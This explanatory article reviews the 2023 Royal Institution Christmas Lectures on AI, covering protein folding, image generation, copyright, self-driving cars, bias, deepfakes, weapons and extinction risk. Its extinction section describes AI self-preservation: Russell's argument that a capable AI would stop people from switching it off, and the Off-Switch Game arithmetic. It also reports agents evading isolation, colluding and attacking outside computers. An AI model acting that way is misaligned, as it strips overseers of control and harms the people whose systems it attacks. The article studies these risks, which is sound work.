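Proteins perform many jobs in living things. Antibodies, for example, help fight disease. Each protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and the chain folds into a particular shape that lets it do its job. Rivka Isaacson, a chemist at King's College London, explained this with a robotic model. According to King's College London's *King's Chemist joins science greats in prestigious Royal Institution Christmas Lecture* (2023), she and Wooldridge also explored what AI could do for future drugs.

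Biologists can read the order of the amino acids in a protein fairly easily, but finding the protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. Trying every possible shape on a computer is hopeless. If each link in a chain of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰ shapes, a number with 48 digits.

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it was trained on known answers, in this case shapes that scientists had already worked out. It also compares the protein with related ones in other species. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch when the chain folds, since a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. AlphaFold then gives a position for each atom and a confidence score for each part of the structure.

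Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool, who represented the AlphaFold team in the lecture, had led a 2021 study that applied AlphaFold to nearly every human protein. AlphaFold gave confident predictions for 58% of the amino acids in those proteins, while experiments had covered 17%. By 2022, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute had put more than 200 million predicted structures in a free database. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

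Much of the remaining 42% probably has no fixed shape. King's named Parkinson's as a disease that misfolded proteins can cause. The protein most closely linked to Parkinson's, alpha-synuclein, is normally floppy, and the harm seems to come when copies of it clump together, so one predicted shape is not much help. AlphaFold also leaves part of the folding problem unsolved, because it predicts the finished shape but not how the chain gets there.

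### What happened to the new drugs?

The Royal Institution said that AlphaFold's predictions "will revolutionise the creation of new drugs across the world". A drug often works by fitting into a pocket in a protein, so knowing the protein's shape helps chemists design the drug. Researchers still have to find out whether blocking that protein helps patients and whether the drug is safe. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. The whole process commonly takes more than ten years, so three years is too short a time to judge that claim.

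Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with AI. In early 2025 he expected its first human trials by the end of that year, but a year later he moved the date to the end of 2026.

Another company, Insilico Medicine, has got further with different software, which it used to choose a protein to target and to design the drug, rentosertib. It tested the drug on 71 people with a disease that scars the lungs. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. The trial shows that AI can help produce a drug worth testing further, but it provides little evidence about AlphaFold.

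### A picture made from noise

In the last part of the lecture, the audience made a collaborative picture with Eric Drass, an artist who works under the name shardcore, and learned how image generators work. The usual method in 2023 was diffusion. During training, the computer takes a picture with a caption and adds random noise, like the speckle on an untuned television. The network then estimates the noise from the noisy picture and the caption. Suppose one dot has a brightness of 80 and the noise raises it to 110. If the network estimates that the noise added 20, it is wrong by 10, and the computer adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. It repeats this with millions of pictures and different amounts of noise.

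To make a new picture, the program starts with only noise. The network treats this as a spoiled picture matching a caption, such as "a penguin on a bus", and estimates what noise to remove. The first estimate is poor, so the program removes only a little noise and runs the network again. Rough shapes appear first, then details. Many generators also make each estimate twice, with and without the caption, and exaggerate the difference so that the picture matches the caption more closely. The same caption produces a different picture each time because the starting noise is different.

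### Who is the creator?

Wooldridge offered three possible answers: the AI, the person who set it to work, or the people whose art it learned from. The case for the AI is the weakest, because the AI has no reason to make one picture rather than another until somebody asks, and it has no use for credit or payment. A US appeals court also ruled in March 2025 that copyright requires a human author.

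The person giving instructions has a better claim, but its strength depends on how many of an artist's choices they make. Typing four words and accepting the first result is little more than ordering a picture, but someone who rejects fifty versions and repaints parts of the last one has made many of those choices. Under British copyright law of 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it, which could mean the user or the company that built the generator. For the picture in the theatre, it might mean Drass and much of the audience.

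Artists whose work is in the training data have a different complaint. Drew Hemment pointed out in *Generative AI Arts* that developers trained the widely available generators on huge collections taken from the internet, without informed consent or acknowledgement. Paying each artist for their share may be impossible, however. A study reported by AIhub in September 2026 removed training examples from a model to see what difference they made, and found that generated images often can't be traced to particular examples and that the link weakens as the collection grows. This undermines any one artist's claim to a particular picture, but artists as a group still have a claim because the generators couldn't exist without their work.

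Courts have so far given mixed rulings on whether the training itself is legal. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. One of them held that fair use did not cover the library of pirated books that Anthropic kept, and the company later settled with authors for $1.5 billion. The other ruled for Meta but said that such training would often be illegal, because it could flood the market with competing works. American courts have also ruled against a company that copied legal summaries to build a rival search tool, though that tool didn't generate new text. In Britain, the High Court ruled in November 2025 that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an illegal copy of Getty Images' photographs, because it doesn't store them. The judge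 did not decide whether the training was legal, because Getty had dropped that claim for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain.

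## What did the third lecture say about the dangers of AI?

"The Future of AI: Dream or a Nightmare?" opened with a ride in a driverless car and then turned to what could go wrong with AI. The Royal Institution described fears about AI as "some justified, others not". Its *The Truth about AI 3/3* lists the names and employers of the ten guests who took part but not their roles in the lecture, so in most cases their jobs are the best guide to what they did.

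### A ride in a driverless car

Wooldridge's host for the ride was probably Paul Newman, an Oxford professor and co-founder of Oxa, which makes software for self-driving vehicles. The lecture explained how such a car senses the road. Many driverless cars combine cameras and radar with lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. If a reflection comes back after 200 billionths of a second, the light has travelled about 60 metres, so the object is about 30 metres away. Neural networks identify pedestrians, cyclists and parked vans, and predict where each will be in a few seconds. The car picks a path that avoids them, and repeats this process many times a second.

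According to the Royal Institution, the car gets better the more it drives. It usually improves through software updates rather than by learning on the road. The company collects recordings from all its cars, looks for moments that went badly, retrains the networks on them and sends every car the new version. One car's near miss can improve thousands of others, but a faulty update would spread just as quickly. In RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026), Wooldridge gives a lethal update as one of his examples of a failure that could turn the public against AI.

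Many AI researchers believe that removing human drivers will eventually make streets much safer, the Royal Institution added. The best evidence so far comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Deaths are still too rare to compare. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so only about three deaths would be expected over that distance with human drivers.

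On 11 November 2026, however, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its city service continued, at more than half a million rides a week. Neural networks tend to fail on rare events, like the lorry-load of stop signs that confused the Tesla, whereas a human driver who has never seen police cars hold back traffic still understands what they are doing. The record supports the claim about safer streets for city driving, but not yet for freeways.

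Wooldridge also said, in Lab News' *Looking under the hood of AI*, that when AI hurts somebody, "the ethical buck stops with the human being" and the fault lies with whoever deployed the system. With a self-driving car, that could be the passenger, the owner or the manufacturer. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles this by making a company responsible for how the car drives itself.

### Bias

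The lecture called bias a "very real danger" and asked how to avoid AI that favours people who resemble its creators. The guest for this part was probably Sue Black of Durham University, a computer scientist known for campaigning for women in technology. (A forensic scientist of the same name gave the 2022 lectures.)

Bias can appear without anybody intending it. Training reduces the total error, so the largest group in the data counts most. In an invented example, a company trains a face recogniser on 900 photographs of light-skinned people and 100 of dark-skinned people, and training could end with either of two sets of weights.

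| | Error rate, light-skinned | Error rate, dark-skinned | Total errors on 900 + 100 photographs | Total errors on 500 + 500 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of weights | 2% | 30% | 48 | 160 |
| Second set of weights | 6% | 6% | 60 | 60 |

Training on the 900 and 100 photographs selects the first set, because it makes 48 errors and the second makes 60. The company could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, although the program fails on nearly a third of dark-skinned faces. Training on 500 photographs of each group selects the second set.

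In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found a similar gap in three commercial programs that classified people as male or female from photographs. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of dark-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of light-skinned men.

Better-balanced photographs help with that problem, but not when the "right answers" are unfair. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting program that had learned from ten years of job applications, most of them from men. The program marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It was copying a pattern in the company's past hiring, and would have done so no matter who wrote the code.

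Wooldridge told Lab News that a perfectly unbiased machine is only a dream, because flawed humans make it. Even flawless programmers would face a mathematical obstacle. Suppose a bank's program flags people it predicts won't repay a loan. In one group of 100 people, 50 won't repay, and in another group of 100, 20 won't. The program catches 80% of the non-payers in each group and wrongly flags 20% of the others, which seems fair. In the first group it flags 40 people correctly and 10 wrongly, so a fifth of its flags are mistakes. In the second it flags 16 correctly and 16 wrongly, so half are mistakes. The bank could make the flags equally reliable, but then the error rates would differ between the groups. Unless the predictions are perfect, somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

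### False news and echo chambers

Vian Bakir, a professor of journalism and political communication, discussed disinformation with Wooldridge for about six minutes. According to Bangor University's *BBC/Royal Institution Christmas Lectures 2023 on AI*, she also advised the production team on deepfakes.

With elections due in many countries in 2024, Bakir's chief concern was micro-targeting, which means sending each person a political message tailored to their interests, hopes and fears. Bakir explained on the Emotional AI Lab's website that it has benefits, such as reaching young adults who often don't vote. But only the people targeted see the message, so if it is false, journalists and political opponents may never learn of it and correct it. She also cited reports that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign used a Facebook advertising tool to find voters who didn't support him and discourage them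 from voting.

The lecture also blamed algorithms for "echo chambers" that help to stir up extreme views. A recommendation program estimates how likely someone is to click on each post and shows them the posts with the highest estimates. If they click on a video claiming that the Moon landings were faked, the program raises its estimates for similar videos. They then see more of these videos and have a narrower selection to click on next.

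That much is well established, but the effect on people's opinions is less clear. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, reports an experiment on more than 23,000 Facebook users during the 2020 American election. The researchers cut the amount of content that users saw from like-minded sources by about a third for three months, and the users' political views became no less extreme. Three months may be too short to undo years of habit, and the participants were adults, whereas the lecture was for teenagers.

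Wooldridge told Evans that misinformation would be "a really big issue" in the coming elections and that social media companies had an obligation to do more about obvious falsehoods. The effect in Britain seems to have been smaller than he feared. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation during the 2024 general election and found no evidence that they changed the result. Bakir's argument is a reason for some caution, because a message sent to a few thousand chosen voters could work without going viral.

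### How to fake a face

The University of Edinburgh's *Royal Institution Christmas Lecture livestream* had advertised "Deep Fake guests who are not quite what they seem". Wooldridge demonstrated deepfakes and asked whether people can still trust their eyes. Alisa Patotskaya probably helped make the fake, since her company, Immersive Fox, generates videos of presenters from a typed script. Hassan Ugail of the University of Bradford may have talked about how to detect fakes, since he works on face recognition. Bradford Literature Festival's *AI Fighting Crime* credits him with helping to unmask the Russian spies behind the 2018 Salisbury poisoning.

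One common method of swapping faces begins with a network called an encoder, which reduces a picture of a face to a few hundred numbers. Another network, a decoder, is trained to rebuild the picture from those numbers. To put Ben's face on a video of Anna, the computer trains one encoder on pictures of both people and a separate decoder for each. Because both decoders use the same encoder, its numbers mostly come to represent things the two faces share, such as the direction of the eyes and whether the mouth is open. Each decoder learns to add one person's features. The computer then encodes a frame of Anna smiling and gives the numbers to Ben's decoder, which draws Ben with the same smile. It does this for every frame and blends in the edges.

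The first network in a voice-cloning system turns a short recording into numbers that represent how the speaker sounds. A second network combines these numbers with a typed sentence and predicts which frequencies the voice would produce at each moment, and a third converts the frequencies into sound. The system has already trained on thousands of other speakers, so it may need only a few seconds of the new speaker's voice.

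Criminals were soon using such tools on a large scale. Early in 2024, within weeks of the broadcast, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. Looking carefully at the screen is a poor defence because the fakes keep improving. It is safer to hang up and ring the person on a number you already have.

### Weapons

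The lecture then asked whether AI controlling weapons could start a war by accident and so threaten human survival. The guest was almost certainly Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London who studies the ethics of military technology. She has told Computer Weekly that companies with products to sell and policymakers "enthralled" by AI increasingly drown out calls for caution.

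Automated systems can escalate even when everybody involved has sensible aims. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used programs to price a textbook about flies. One set its price at 0.998 times its rival's, while the rival charged 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and the book reached $23.7 million before anyone stepped in. Two defence systems that each responded a little more strongly to the other's alerts could escalate the same way, perhaps within minutes. A person takes longer to respond but can doubt the data. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

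Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that machines don't panic or take revenge, and that some missiles arrive too fast for a human to respond. This is a good argument for automatic defences on a ship, but a weaker one for weapons that choose human targets, because a person often has time to decide and a mistake kills somebody.

Governments have moved slowly. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The Pentagon wants its new Autonomous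 Warfare Command to start work by October 2027, according to DefenseScoop, a year before the text is due.

Wooldridge had suggested to Lab News that agreements on land mines were a sign of what might be possible. The 1997 treaty banning them greatly reduced their use, but the United States, Russia and China, the countries that matter most for AI weapons, never joined.

### Could AI cause human extinction?

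Superintelligent AI would be better than people at nearly every intellectual task. The lecture presented it as a possible source of radical solutions to problems such as climate change, but warned that people need to think carefully about what they let AI control. One of the guests was Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The Royal Institution's summary doesn't quote him, but his views were well known from his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures.

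People usually build AI by setting a goal and having the machine look for the best way to achieve it. Russell argues that a badly chosen goal does little harm when the machine is weak, but that a very capable machine will find methods nobody expected and give no weight to anything its designers forgot to include. In one of his examples, people ask a superintelligent system to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic, and it finds a chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The system would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't finish the task once it is off. None of this requires malice or consciousness. Gran Turismo Sophy's deliberate crashes were a harmless case of the same problem.

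His remedy is to build machines that are unsure what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues worked out the reasoning in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a machine thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead without asking, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it asks first, and people allow the plan only when it is good, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the machine does best by letting people stop it.

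But a machine that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by asking. If people judge the plan wrongly 40% of the time, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, the same as going ahead. If they are wrong more often, the machine does better by ignoring them. And nobody has shown how to build this kind of uncertainty reliably into a large language model.

In 2023, Wooldridge told Evans that nobody had ever given him "a plausible scenario" for AI as an existential risk, and that anyone who looked inside ChatGPT would see that it wasn't going to crawl out of the computer and take over. He also thought the subject drew attention away from more immediate harms. His example was a teenager who is too embarrassed to see a doctor, asks a chatbot instead and gets bad advice. He said people would die because companies were releasing products without proper safeguards.

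Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested for crowding out in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In experiments with more than 10,000 people, reading about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The experiments measured only public opinion. Wooldridge could still be right about ministers and research funders, because their time and money are limited.

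In *Transcript for Interview with Michael Wooldridge* (Bi, 2025), Wooldridge called the idea of machines improving themselves until they escape human control "deeply implausible". He thought people took it seriously because even a small chance of the worst possible outcome seems worth worrying about, and because stories of creations that turn on their makers, such as Frankenstein, have a deep appeal. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives an example of the first kind of reasoning in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where he says that reducing the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average. The multiplication is correct, but nobody knows how to measure a change of 0.1%. Neither of Wooldridge's explanations addresses Russell's argument, which is based on how the machines work and doesn't require the probability to be tiny.

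Events have since weakened Wooldridge's reassurance about ChatGPT. It relied on the program stopping after it produced text, but companies now build agents, which use a language model to run commands, read the results and continue for hours. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's agents had evaded their isolation, worked together and attacked another company's computers. *Is AI getting out of control?* (Chua, 2026) summarises the episode, which fits Russell's account of harm without malice. It is still far from extinction, which would require AI to overcome human resistance everywhere.

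Experts still disagree about how likely that is. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that estimate but is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people, which is close to what Wooldridge said in 2023. Both dangers could be real, and people can guard against both.

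Wooldridge had become more worried by 2026, though about a different kind of disaster. RNZ reported in March that he expected a major AI failure because companies were rushing products to market. His examples included the lethal car update and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. A month earlier, in his Royal Society Faraday Prize lecture, "This Is Not the AI We Were Promised", he had argued that language models are often inconsistent, struggle to revise their beliefs given new information and lack awareness of the world around them, according to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026).

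These weaknesses are a good reason to expect accidents, and they don't justify dismissing Russell's concern. A system that is inconsistent and lacks self-awareness can still do serious damage if it is capable enough and connected to something important.

### Kicking the robot dog

Near the end, the lecture covered how people should treat intelligent machines and how the audience felt about kicking a robot dog. Maurice Fallon of the Oxford Robotics Institute, who works on walking robots, probably brought the dog. Perla Maiolino, also at Oxford, develops robots with a sense of touch. Kate Devlin of King's College London studies people's relationships with machines, so she was a natural guest for this discussion.

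Engineers shove four-legged robots to test their balance. The robot's sensors measure how far it has tipped, and its computer moves the legs to stop it falling. There is no good reason to think this hurts the robot, but many people dislike watching it. At a workshop in 2013, the researcher Kate Darling gave people toy robot dinosaurs to play with and then asked them to destroy them. They refused until Darling threatened to destroy all the dinosaurs unless somebody destroyed one.

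Such reluctance may be more than a mistake about what the machine feels. Immanuel Kant argued that cruelty to animals makes people harder towards one another, and the same might be true of cruelty to convincing robots. Wooldridge took a similar view. He told BBC Science Focus that he swears at Excel most days and sees nothing wrong with it, but that abusing a robot with a human head and eyes would come much closer to abusing a person. This was why he had a rule against presenting AI as human. He told Lab News, "If you want empathy, then don't look to a machine," but he was more sympathetic to AI companions for lonely or housebound people.

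Ai-Da, the robot that painted his portrait at the start of the series, breaks his rule because it has a woman's face and name. Probably nobody in the theatre mistook it for a person, but he also objects to machines that merely look human enough to make abusing them feel wrong. Many people who would kick the dog would hesitate to kick Ai-Da, though there is no more reason to think Ai-Da would feel it than the dog would.
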